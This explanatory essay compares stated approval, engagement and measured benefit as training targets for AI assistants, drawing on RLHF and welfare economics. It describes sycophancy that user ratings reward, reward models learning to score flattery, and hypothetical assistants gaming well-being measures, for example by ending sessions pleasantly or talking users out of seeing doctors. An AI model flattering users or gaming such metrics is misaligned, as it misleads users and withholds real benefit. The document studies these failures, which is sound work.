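# Stated approval versus realized benefit as targets for aligning AI assistants

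## What user feedback measures and how it trains an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers have further trained to answer questions and carry out requests. In part of this training, developers collect people's ratings and comparisons of the assistant's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people favored. This assumes that a reply people like is usually a reply that helps them. When what people like differs from what helps them, developers have to choose whether to target what users say they like, what leaves them better off, or what they would approve of later, knowing how things turned out. Economists have a related problem, because people often pay a different amount for something than they told a survey they would.

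### The business plan

Suppose a user wants to quit her job and start a company that delivers lunches to small offices. She pastes her plan into an assistant and asks for its opinion. At her prices, each delivery costs more than the lunch earns, so the company would lose more money the more it sold. The assistant could praise the plan, call the market promising and offer a slogan, or it could show her the delivery arithmetic and politely explain that the business would lose money.

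If she presses the thumbs-up button, the developer learns that she liked the reply enough to press it, before anything has happened to the business. The developer learns very little if she doesn't rate the reply. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a set of design guidelines, makes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons the main entry point for feedback and advises keeping feedback optional, so the ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

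In a side-by-side comparison, she sees both replies and picks one. This may help the critical reply, since praise is less convincing next to a calculation that shows the company losing money. But her choice only ranks the two replies. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred reply need not be correct and may only be less bad than the other.

Session length is harder to interpret. After praise, the user might spend a happy evening naming her company and designing menus, while criticism could lead her to leave within five minutes or spend two hours revising her prices. A return visit is also ambiguous, because she might want more encouragement, have found that the arithmetic was right, or need help closing the company because it is failing.

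The most direct evidence of whether the reply helped her is the state of the business a year later, which the developer will probably never see. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or solved the problem that brought them there. Even a developer who saw the accounts would need to know what would have happened without the assistant. Perhaps a friend would have spotted the flaw anyway. And if the critical reply worked, she may have kept her job and never started the business, so there would be no accounts to show that she avoided a failure.

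These signals fall into three groups. *Stated approval* is what users say about a response when asked, including thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices. *Engagement* is what users do with the product, such as how long they spend on it and how often they return. *Realized benefit* is how much better off users are because of the assistant, judged by outcomes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes similarly between endorsement, changes in use and reported outcomes, and warns that these measures can inform one another but are not interchangeable.

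### From comparisons to training

Developers use people's opinions to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes the recipe OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The developer first trains the model on about 10,000 example answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. People then compare pairs of replies, and for InstructGPT these comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.

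The comparisons go into a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which reply people will prefer. It gives each reply a single number, its score, written r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives reply A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer the praise for the lunch company to the criticism, the best fit for that pair alone gives the praise a lead of ln(80/20), or about 1.39 points. In practice one network has to fit many thousands of pairs at once, so it learns what the winning replies have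 in common. If praise beats criticism on enough business plans, the model will also score praise highly on plans that no rater has read.

The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so no point on the scale marks where a reply stops helping and starts doing harm. If both replies would seriously harm the user, the raters still pick one, and the reward model learns from the pair just as it would from two good replies. The size of the difference also doesn't show how much is at stake. An 80–20 split over which greeting is friendlier gives a score difference of 1.39, and so does an 80–20 split over advice about someone's life savings.

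In the last step, the assistant writes replies to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model holds the process back. In symbols, training maximizes the average of

r(prompt, reply) − β × (distance from the starting model)

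where a larger β keeps the assistant closer to where it began. The score usually covers one whole reply and arrives at once. Nothing that happens to the lunch company afterwards can enter the sum unless somebody measures it and puts it there. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem: the longer the wait for an outcome, the sparser and noisier the feedback, and training follows whatever signal is plentiful.

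The people who compare replies are often not the users. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce much of the data for the best-known models. A paid rater who reads the lunch plan has neither savings nor pride at stake, so her choice could differ from the owner's in either direction. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is that prompt writers may reward *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user where the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Outside raters can also misjudge replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

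Raters also disagree often, at least about conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair. The reward models predicted a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, barely better than before training, but reached 71 to 73% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

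### Other signals in current training

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers can reward the model for correct answers without relying on anyone's opinion. For other tasks, an AI model can replace the human rater. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. In Anthropic's version, called constitutional AI, a model compares two replies against a principle from a written list. Developers also have models write a *rubric*, a checklist for one prompt, and grade replies against it. A grader with a rubric could check a reply about the lunch plan for the delivery arithmetic, if the rubric included it.

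The written principles have grown into long public documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), separates a user's immediate desires from their final goals and long-term wellbeing, and explicitly rejects "pleasing the user" as the meaning of helpfulness. A model that followed it would tell the lunch entrepreneur about her delivery costs.

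*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic co-authors, calls the role of human feedback in this stage of training central. Feedback from actual users can shape an assistant in two ways. A developer can use it as a reward, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days. A developer can also use it to decide which model to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing candidate models on a small share of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A company that never trained on user feedback could therefore still end up with a more agreeable assistant if it kept launching the candidates that users liked best.

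Nie and colleagues at Meta tried using user signals as rewards. Their stated goal was engagement, and their main reward came from the annotators' comparisons, but they also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The thumbs-up model favored long answers over clarifying questions, because users tended to skip the button on an early question and press it on the final answer. For the lunch plan, though, "What does one delivery cost you?" may well be the most useful thing an adviser could ask. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to score flattery highly. After an experiment with one version failed, the team stopped using these signals as direct rewards but still used them to help choose training examples.

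### Stated preference, revealed preference and welfare

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, revealed preferences and welfare. A *stated preference* is what a person reports wanting or valuing when asked. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from the person's choices, assuming that people choose what they want. *Welfare* is how well the person's life goes, judged by their actual interests. Realized benefit is the part of a user's welfare that the assistant is responsible for.

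A side-by-side comparison of two responses records a stated preference, because the user gives up nothing by picking one. She can pick the response that praises her and still act on the criticism in the other. By contrast, she gives up money when she pays for a subscription, time when she comes back the next day, and a salary when she quits her job.

Economic analysis usually treats people's choices, or revealed preferences, as a good enough measure of their welfare. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) name five warning signs that they aren't: people accept a default without actively choosing, the decision is complicated, they have little experience of it, someone is marketing to them, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. Their own evidence comes from retirement saving at four companies. After six months, 25% to 43% of new employees were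 in the savings plan when they had to sign up themselves, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The workers' interests are unlikely to have changed with the enrollment method, so at least one of these sets of choices is a poor guide to those interests.

The lunch entrepreneur shows several of the warning signs. This is her first company, the costs are complicated, and the result is a year off. The delay alone can give her conflicting preferences, as a calculation from Beshears and colleagues shows. Suppose she counts anything in the future at half its value, the unpleasantness of hearing the criticism and redoing the plan is 4, and the later benefit is 6. If she is asked today whether she wants honest criticism next week, she halves both numbers and gets −2 + 3 = +1, so she says yes. When the moment comes, the unpleasantness counts in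 full and the sum is −4 + 3 = −1, so she prefers the praise. Both are her preferences, and her behavior alone cannot settle which one an assistant should serve.

### Two gaps

All this fits into one line of arithmetic:

stated value − benefit = (stated value − choice) + (choice − benefit)

"Choice" means the value that a person's behavior implies, such as the most she actually pays. The equation holds for any numbers, since the middle term cancels. The equation is useful because the *statement–choice gap* and the *choice–benefit gap* have different causes and need different remedies.

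A hypothetical example shows how far stated approval and realized benefit can diverge. Suppose that without advice the user has an even chance of starting the lunch company, which would lose her $6,000. Her expected loss is then $3,000. Praise makes her certain to start, which adds $3,000 to that expected loss, while criticism stops her and reduces it to zero. Suppose also that she enjoys the praise more, would say so, and would pay more for it.

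| | Praising reply | Critical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value | $50 | $10 |
| Choice (what she pays) | $20 | $5 |
| Benefit | −$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Statement–choice gap | $30 | $5 |
| Choice–benefit gap | $3,020 | −$2,995 |
| Stated value − benefit | $3,050 | −$2,990 |

Using her payments instead of her statements removes $30 of the $3,050 error for the praising reply. It slightly increases the error for the critical reply, because she had already undervalued that advice and the correction lowers its value further. The praising reply still ranks first by either measure. The correction would help more if, for example, a user praised a reply out of politeness and then sensibly ignored it, because most of the error would then be the gap between what the user said and what they chose. Ratings are harder to correct this way because the subtraction needs all three quantities in the same units,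 and a reward model's score has no unit or zero point.

The statement–choice gap is the one economists know best, from work on *contingent valuation*, a survey method for goods without a market price, such as a clean lake or the survival of a species. An interviewer describes the good and a way of paying for it, perhaps a tax, and asks for the respondent's *willingness to pay*, the most they would pay for it. To test these answers, researchers compare them with the answers of people who actually have to pay. The difference is called *hypothetical bias*, and stated amounts are usually higher than actual payments. Researchers mostly don't measure whether the buyers were better off for their purchase.

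The dispute about assistants concerns two possible gaps, one between a user's thumbs-up and what the user goes on to do, and another between what the user does and what benefits them. In feedback from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with a marked potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They judged that potential from the transcripts and mostly could not see what the users did next, so the size of any harm is unknown.

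People who have thought about the training target fall into three camps. The first would train on users' approval because it considers users the best available judges of what they want. The second would train on measured benefit. Anderson and colleagues, for example, ask providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. The third would train on *reflective endorsement*, the approval a user would give later, after learning the consequences and thinking about them.

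## The case for training on what users approve of

"Training on approval" can refer to two policies. The developer can collect thumbs-ups and side-by-side comparisons and train the model to win more of them, or train the model to follow users' standing choices, meaning the instructions and settings they pick in advance and can change. The lunch entrepreneur might write in her settings, "Always check my numbers before you comment on an idea," but then give a thumbs-up to a reply that praised her plan without checking anything.

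People defend approval as a training target on four grounds: users know their own lives, competent adults are entitled to decide for themselves, approval is cheap to collect, and a company that answers to its users has less room to impose its own values. Most of these are stronger reasons for following a user's instructions than for training on their thumbs-up ratings.

### What users know

Which reply is best for the entrepreneur depends on what she wants and on her circumstances. She knows whether she has two years of savings, a cousin with a van, or a job she can't stand, and the developer doesn't. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. OpenAI concedes that its models have access only to the current interaction and rarely have information about the user's full situation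 or what she will do with the answer.

This supports training on her thumbs-up only if she can also tell from a reply whether it serves her aims. Often she can. If she asks for a firm but friendly letter to her landlord, she is the best judge of whether the letter sounds right. But she asked about the business plan because she didn't know whether it would work, so her approval of the answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Her instruction to check the numbers doesn't have this problem, because she only has to know that she wants the company to make money. The argument also covers only users, since paid raters know nothing about her savings or her cousin.

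Some philosophers and many economists give preferences a larger role. On a *preference-satisfaction theory* of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. But she can feel satisfied without getting it. The entrepreneur wants a profitable company, and a reply predicting profits doesn't give her one. Praise would satisfy any wish she has for an evening's encouragement, but she presumably cares more about her savings.

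### Who decides

Mill also argued that other people may not force a competent adult to do something, or stop them from doing it, purely for that adult's own good, though they may argue, persuade and plead. On his view, an assistant may tell the entrepreneur that she will lose money on every delivery, as long as she stays free to go ahead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's rules for its models, compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back on a request that would hurt the user but respects the user's final decision. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first making the user justify the company ethically.

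Respect for autonomy is a good reason to help the entrepreneur with her loan application once she has heard the criticism and decided to go ahead, but it is a poor reason to reward praise. She pressed the thumbs-up button because she liked a reply. Nobody asked her whether the assistant should flatter her next time, or flatter other people with worse plans, and she might well have said no. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists critical feedback among the things people had requested, without giving the number of people who asked for it.

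### Sugden's opportunity criterion

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden defends choice without assuming that people choose well. His *opportunity criterion* is that having more options serves a person's interests better than having fewer, whatever she turns out to prefer. He has in mind a "responsible agent," someone who treats her past, present and future actions all as her own.

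Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, illustrates this with a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She can't know whether at 80 she will want to take a cruise, pay for dementia care or leave money to stray dogs, but she can already tell that a larger pension is better. Similarly, the entrepreneur can want a capable assistant that takes direction even though she doesn't know what she will ask of it next year.

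Sugden criticizes economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors of attention, information or self-control. He thinks they assume an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that they have never explained how this agent reasons. A person's sense of what matters may change with context, just as her choices do. The entrepreneur who wants praise tonight and honesty next week may have no deeper preference that decides between them. If so, a developer who trained an assistant on what she "really" wants would be inventing that preference.

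That is a serious objection to the rival targets, but it gives little support for using ratings, because the criterion ranks sets of options and a thumbs-up rates a single reply. An assistant that will praise or criticize on request gives the user more options than one that has learned only to praise. Nobody could list all those options in advance. Sugden (2010) had already argued in *Opportunity as mutual advantage* that measuring opportunity by the contents of a person's option set overlooks how open-ended opportunity is.

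Sugden's criterion also conflicts with some standing instructions. Mitrouchev discusses Sugden's example of Jane, who can choose fruit or cake in each of two periods and would like to remove the cake from the second. By the criterion, keeping both options serves her interests better, but respecting her choice would mean letting her remove the cake.

### Cost and speed

Users can rate an answer within seconds, but the results of following it, such as a failed business, may take a year to appear. Ratings are also cheap. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, so one comparison for each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts would cost at least about $33,000. Training on ratings also worked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the resulting models followed users' intentions much better than their predecessor, GPT-3, and were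 more truthful and less toxic, although the main test was again which answers human raters preferred.

Benefit is also harder to define than approval. If the lunch company fails after a happy and instructive year, a developer who measures benefit must decide what the year was worth, while one who measures approval can let the owner decide.

The weakness of ratings is that they can all err in the same direction. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users a reply helps, and the thumbs-up rate overstates it by 5 percentage points. Collecting more ratings never shrinks that error. If the developer instead follows up n users at random and finds out what happened to them, the typical error is

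√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true share. With p at one half and n at 100, this is also 5 points, so an unlimited supply of biased ratings is about as accurate as the outcomes of 100 users. But 100 users for each of 33,000 prompts would mean 3.3 million follow-ups. A developer could get by with far fewer, because a reward model carries lessons from one prompt to another, but ratings would still be much easier to get. Feasibility is the one argument that favors ratings of single replies in particular, and its strength depends on the size of the bias.

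### Keeping the company's values out

A developer who trains an assistant on something other than users' approval has to decide what is good for users. OpenAI gives this as a reason for having its models follow instructions. It says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one the models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained them to obey or disobey based on its own view of what is good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." It doesn't expect more intelligent models to solve this problem, because many questions of value have no single answer that everyone can accept.

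The first draft of the Model Spec, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included "Benefit humanity" among the objectives for model behavior. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI instructed the model never to act directly for humanity's benefit unless someone explicitly asked it to. That edition also gives wide latitude to outside developers who build products on the models. OpenAI allows this because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors, but competition can only discourage restrictions that users notice.

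Training on everyone's ratings together can impose values as well, namely the majority's. Take the 80 raters out of 100 who preferred praise for the lunch plan, which gave praise a lead of 1.39 points. Training weighs that lead against the penalty β for drifting from the starting model. With the usual measure of distance, the best the training can do is to multiply the starting odds of praise over criticism by

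exp(1.39 / β)

If the starting model praised and criticized equally often, β = 1 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of praise, and β = 0.25 gives about 256 to 1. The 20 people who wanted criticism would then get it about once in 257 replies. An assistant that let each person choose could satisfy all 100. The company also decides whose ratings to collect and how to word the question, so its own values can still affect the result.

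### The October 2026 Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care over everyone their work affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of faithfulness, the foundation of the approach, as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them."

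That is very different from maximizing thumbs-ups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticizes models that optimize for "immediate approval." The passage also warns against a model privately deciding what someone really wants, since that would substitute its judgment for theirs. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of her later view as a decision she has already made.

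*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should not tell people what it predicts they want to hear. OpenAI had explained in March that only an explicit instruction should override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, so that any shift stays visible. Training on thumbs-ups could shift these defaults without any such instruction.

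The new Spec includes an example almost identical to Jane's problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake. Both placing the order immediately and flatly refusing count as violations. The model should ask whether she intends an exception or would like to wait before deciding. She keeps the option of cake, as Sugden's criterion requires, and her earlier request still has some effect. This case is easy because answering the question takes her only a few seconds. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

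OpenAI writes the Spec and sets limits that no user can change, so users' verdicts do not decide everything. In March it also pointed to its commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good.

### Which mistakes an advocate can concede

An advocate of approval can admit that users approve of some things by mistake without giving up the position. The easiest mistakes to admit are those caused by false information. Sugden discusses economist Douglas Bernheim's example of Norma, who chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers what she heard and expects bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one. Sugden grants that correcting a choice like this may be unobjectionable. The entrepreneur makes the same kind of mistake if she approves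 of the praise because she thinks a delivery costs $3 when it costs $6, and she would probably withdraw her approval herself when she saw the bill.

Advocates of training on approval can also account for users' hasty decisions, as long as users control how the assistant guards against them. For example, a user can ask the assistant to hold her angry emails until morning, or to question her when she orders cake.

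Other supposed errors are harder for an advocate of training on approval to concede. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value investments described either by the final payout or by the rate of return. For example, $100 that grows at 6% a year for 12 years is the same investment as $100 that becomes $201 in 12 years. When people who misunderstood compound interest valued the two descriptions differently, the researchers treated the payout-based valuation as the correct one. Sugden replies that the descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that someone with no training in finance may not be calculating a cash flow at all. An advocate who accepts the researchers' correction lets the expert choose the standard. In the lunch plan, the cost of a delivery is a matter of fact, but whether a 30% chance of success is worth leaving a job for is up to the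 entrepreneur.

Manipulation is a bigger problem because the assistant itself produces the approval. Markets have a similar problem. Sugden would regulate firms that make their prices needlessly complicated, and Mitrouchev objects that advertising and framing also shape what people buy. An advocate of training on approval can rule out deception and hidden pressure by arguing that users wouldn't knowingly accept them from an adviser. But that rule can't come from the ratings, since successful flattery raises them. Instructions are safer because the entrepreneur can write hers before the assistant comments on her plan, though months of flattery might change what she asks for.

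An advocate of training on user approval cannot concede that users regularly approve of what harms them even when they have the facts, take their time and face no manipulation. If that were true, approval would be the wrong target however carefully a developer collected it.

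## The case for training on measured benefit

Users rate a reply before acting on it. This matters little for code, because they soon find out whether it runs, but advice about a marriage or a career has almost all of its effect on the user after the rating. Advocates of measured benefit want developers to find out what happened and train on that.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time. After several weeks of such answers, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, although no single reply was wrong. A rater who knew all the facts and judged each reply carefully could still miss the harm, because it comes from the whole series.

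### An opt-in mode

According to Anderson and colleagues, training on approval settles three questions by default: over what period to judge the assistant, whose interests count, and what role the assistant plays. The period is currently one turn of conversation. They would instead wait days or weeks, then ask whether the user sees the situation more clearly, regrets a decision, or has made progress toward a goal.

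At present, only the current user's interests count. If someone wants help writing an angry message to a sister, for example, nobody collects the sister's rating. The proposed mode would add limits on harm to other people and on damage to a shared understanding of the facts. Developers would also check whether the assistant challenges some groups of users more than others.

Today's assistants mostly comply unless a safety rule applies. Anderson and colleagues want users to choose whether the assistant acts as a *concierge*, which carries out requests, a *collaborator*, which thinks a problem through with them, or a *coach*, which challenges them. The lunch entrepreneur might want a concierge for her menus and a coach for her prices. When the coach disagrees with her, it should briefly explain why, and she can overrule it.

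Anderson and colleagues don't ask for benefit to replace approval everywhere. They still consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for summarizing, coding and looking things up. Users would have to choose the mode trained on benefit, and providers could leave the ordinary assistant as it is.

A provider might answer that it could build a coach with written instructions and a menu button, without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model to please will keep undermining such instructions. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and the instructions are easy enough to try first.

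### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's *Back to Bentham?* (1997) sets out the economic theory behind this position, which separates two meanings of "utility." *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. *Experienced utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility, and an observer could not detect that difference from his choices alone.

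People with ordinary memories can make a similar mistake. In one experiment, 32 participants completed two trials. In the short trial, they held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Most found the extra 30 seconds less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one, even though it included all the pain of the short one and more.

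Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak–end rule*, under which people remember an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among the 21 participants whose pain clearly eased, the average pain rating was 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain peaked at 60 seconds, the rule gives 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5, for the long one. Seventeen of the 21 chose the long trial.

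To call that choice a mistake, one needs a way of adding up experience. Kahneman and colleagues start from three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better. With some technical assumptions, these imply that

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero to a neutral feeling. A minute counts the same whenever it occurs. That would settle the entrepreneur's conflict between wanting honest criticism next week and praise tonight: if her numbers measure experience, the later benefit of 6 outweighs the unpleasantness of 4 on either day.

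The experiments covered only short episodes that people passively endured, and Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has separately judged that experience is what matters. Their findings also complicate measuring benefit by asking users a month later, because users would answer from memory. If people remember a coaching session the way participants remembered the cold-water trials, an assistant could raise its scores by ending every session pleasantly.

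Researchers can avoid some of this by prompting people at random moments to report how they feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered replacing surveys of stated preference with the day reconstruction method, in which people recall the previous day episode by episode. One of their reasons was that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

### What counts as a benefit

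Experienced utility fits *hedonism*, the theory that a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they lay attached to it and believed it was all real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism on this basis alone, because a hedonist can say that valuing real achievement is a habit that makes people happier. *Objective-list theories* hold instead that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person regardless of any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

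Suppose the entrepreneur takes an evening course in bookkeeping. In one exercise, she must work out how many lunches a company has to sell each month to break even if it charges $10 for each lunch, spends $7 on each one, and has fixed costs of $1,200 a month. She asks an assistant, which could give her the answer, 400, or withhold it and ask how much each lunch contributes to the fixed costs. She would probably give the thumbs-up to the first reply.

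A hedonist would compare how she feels over time. If the question brings her 20 minutes of frustration at −2 a minute and then 10 minutes of satisfaction at +3, its total is −10. If she gets the answer instead, she spends the same half hour reading a novel at +1 a minute, for a total of +30, so the hedonist would prefer to give her the answer. But if not understanding the method later causes her an hour of worry at −1 a minute, the answer's total falls to −30 and the hedonist would prefer the question.

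On an objective list theory that includes knowledge, the question has something in its favor even if she drops the course and never uses the method again. But many lists also include autonomy, which counts in favor of giving her the answer she asked for. On a preference-satisfaction theory, which response is better depends on whether she cares more about finishing the exercise or learning to do it.

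Critics call objective list theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which knowledge, for example, benefits a person only if she enjoys or wants it. A developer can measure benefit without settling this debate, but each available measure favors some of these theories over others.

### What a developer could measure

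*Task success* is the easiest outcome to collect. It records whether the code passed its tests, the landlord replied to the letter, or the user reached a goal she named in advance. Results can arrive within minutes, though some goals take months. But task success doesn't measure whether the task was worth doing. If the entrepreneur asks for a business plan and gets a polished one for a company that loses money on every delivery, the assistant is still counted as successful. A system trained on this measure could also steer people toward goals that are easy to reach.

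A *test without the assistant* shows what the user can do alone. A developer could give one at the end of a lesson and another a few weeks later, and the bookkeeping student who had worked out the break-even point herself might do better on both. Such a test measures only the skills it covers, not whether she will ever need them without help. An assistant trained to raise these scores might drill people on likely questions or withhold answers from someone who just needs a number. If the reward were improvement between two tests, the assistant could also increase it by making the user do badly on the first.

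*Health* matters on every theory of well-being, at least as a means. Developers could ask users to rate it, or ask permission to see medical records. Some results, such as better sleep, could show within days, while others take years. Self-ratings can rise because an assistant has reassured a user who is ill. Records can also make users look healthier than they are, since an assistant that talked people out of seeing a doctor would reduce the number of diagnoses.

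Researchers often measure *loneliness* with three questions from the University of California, Los Angeles: how often people feel left out, feel isolated from others, and feel that they lack companionship. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Canadian study, scored "hardly ever" as 1, "some of the time" as 2 and "often" as 3, for a total between 3 and 9, and classed people as lonely if they scored 5 or more. The short scale agrees well with the original 20-question version; *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* cites a correlation of 0.82.

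Suppose someone hardly ever feels left out, sometimes feels isolated and often feels she lacks companionship, for a total of 6. If she starts talking to a chatbot every night and now hardly ever feels she lacks companionship, her total drops to 4 and she no longer counts as lonely, though she sees no more people than before. A hedonist could accept this change as a real benefit. Someone whose list of goods includes friendship would also want to know whether the chatbot was a friend, which the three questions don't measure.

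*Life satisfaction* is a broader judgment. Diener's *The Satisfaction with Life Scale* asks people how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with five statements such as "I am satisfied with life" and "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life." A developer could send out the survey at any time, but it is poorly suited to detecting the effect of a single recent conversation. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* notes that the scale has no time frame. Scores are also fairly stable. NovoPsych, a provider of psychological tests, gives correlations of 0.82 between scores two months apart and 0.54 between scores four years apart. An assistant could raise scores by persuading people to want less, or by flattering them about their lives as it might now flatter them about their business plans.

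*The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) divides well-being into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and measures each with three questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight more questions cover overall happiness, negative emotion, loneliness and physical health. Butler and Kern chose questions about life "in general" rather than the past week because they wanted to capture lasting states. They had not yet tested whether attempts to improve people's lives change the scores.

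The overall score is the average of the 15 main questions and the one on happiness. One of the 15 is how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy. If a chatbot keeps a user absorbed until two in the morning and her answer rises from 4 to 10, her overall score rises by 6/16, or almost 0.4 points. Her answers on loneliness, sadness and health could get worse without directly changing that score. Butler and Kern advise against reducing the results to a single number and prefer to show a profile. But a developer who trains on the profile still has to decide how to weigh meaning against positive emotion.

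Anderson and colleagues would use scales like these for whole studies, alongside outcomes specific to the decision at hand, and would train on follow-up answers only where researchers had validated them. Validation is needed because answers about regret, one of their own examples, can mislead. If criticism persuades the entrepreneur to keep her job, she may regret never having tried, because she doesn't see the losses she avoided. Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo go further in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. They want many different measures of well-being, with none used as a direct target for optimization. On that view, developers should use outcomes to check their models, and the case for *training* on measured benefit is much weaker.

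### Tracing an outcome to the assistant

Even a perfect measure of someone's life would say little about one conversation, because the rest of that life affects it too. Developers can deal with this by assigning users at random to different versions of an assistant and comparing the averages. The difficulty is the number of people required. Overall PERMA scores in Butler and Kern's combined sample had a standard deviation of 1.66 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

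15.7 × (1.66 / d)²

people. A difference of 0.1 points takes about 4,300 people per group. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand helps a great deal: with the correlation of 0.88 that Butler and Kern found over two weeks, the number falls to just under 1,000. But if the change to the assistant is worth only 0.01 points, both figures grow a hundredfold.

Large companies have enough users for such trials. The trials show which version of the assistant did better, but training also requires identifying which replies were responsible. This is easier when the measured outcome is closer to the conversation. For example, a test on break-even points measures the effect of a bookkeeping lesson better than a life-satisfaction score does, but it leaves out most of the student's life.

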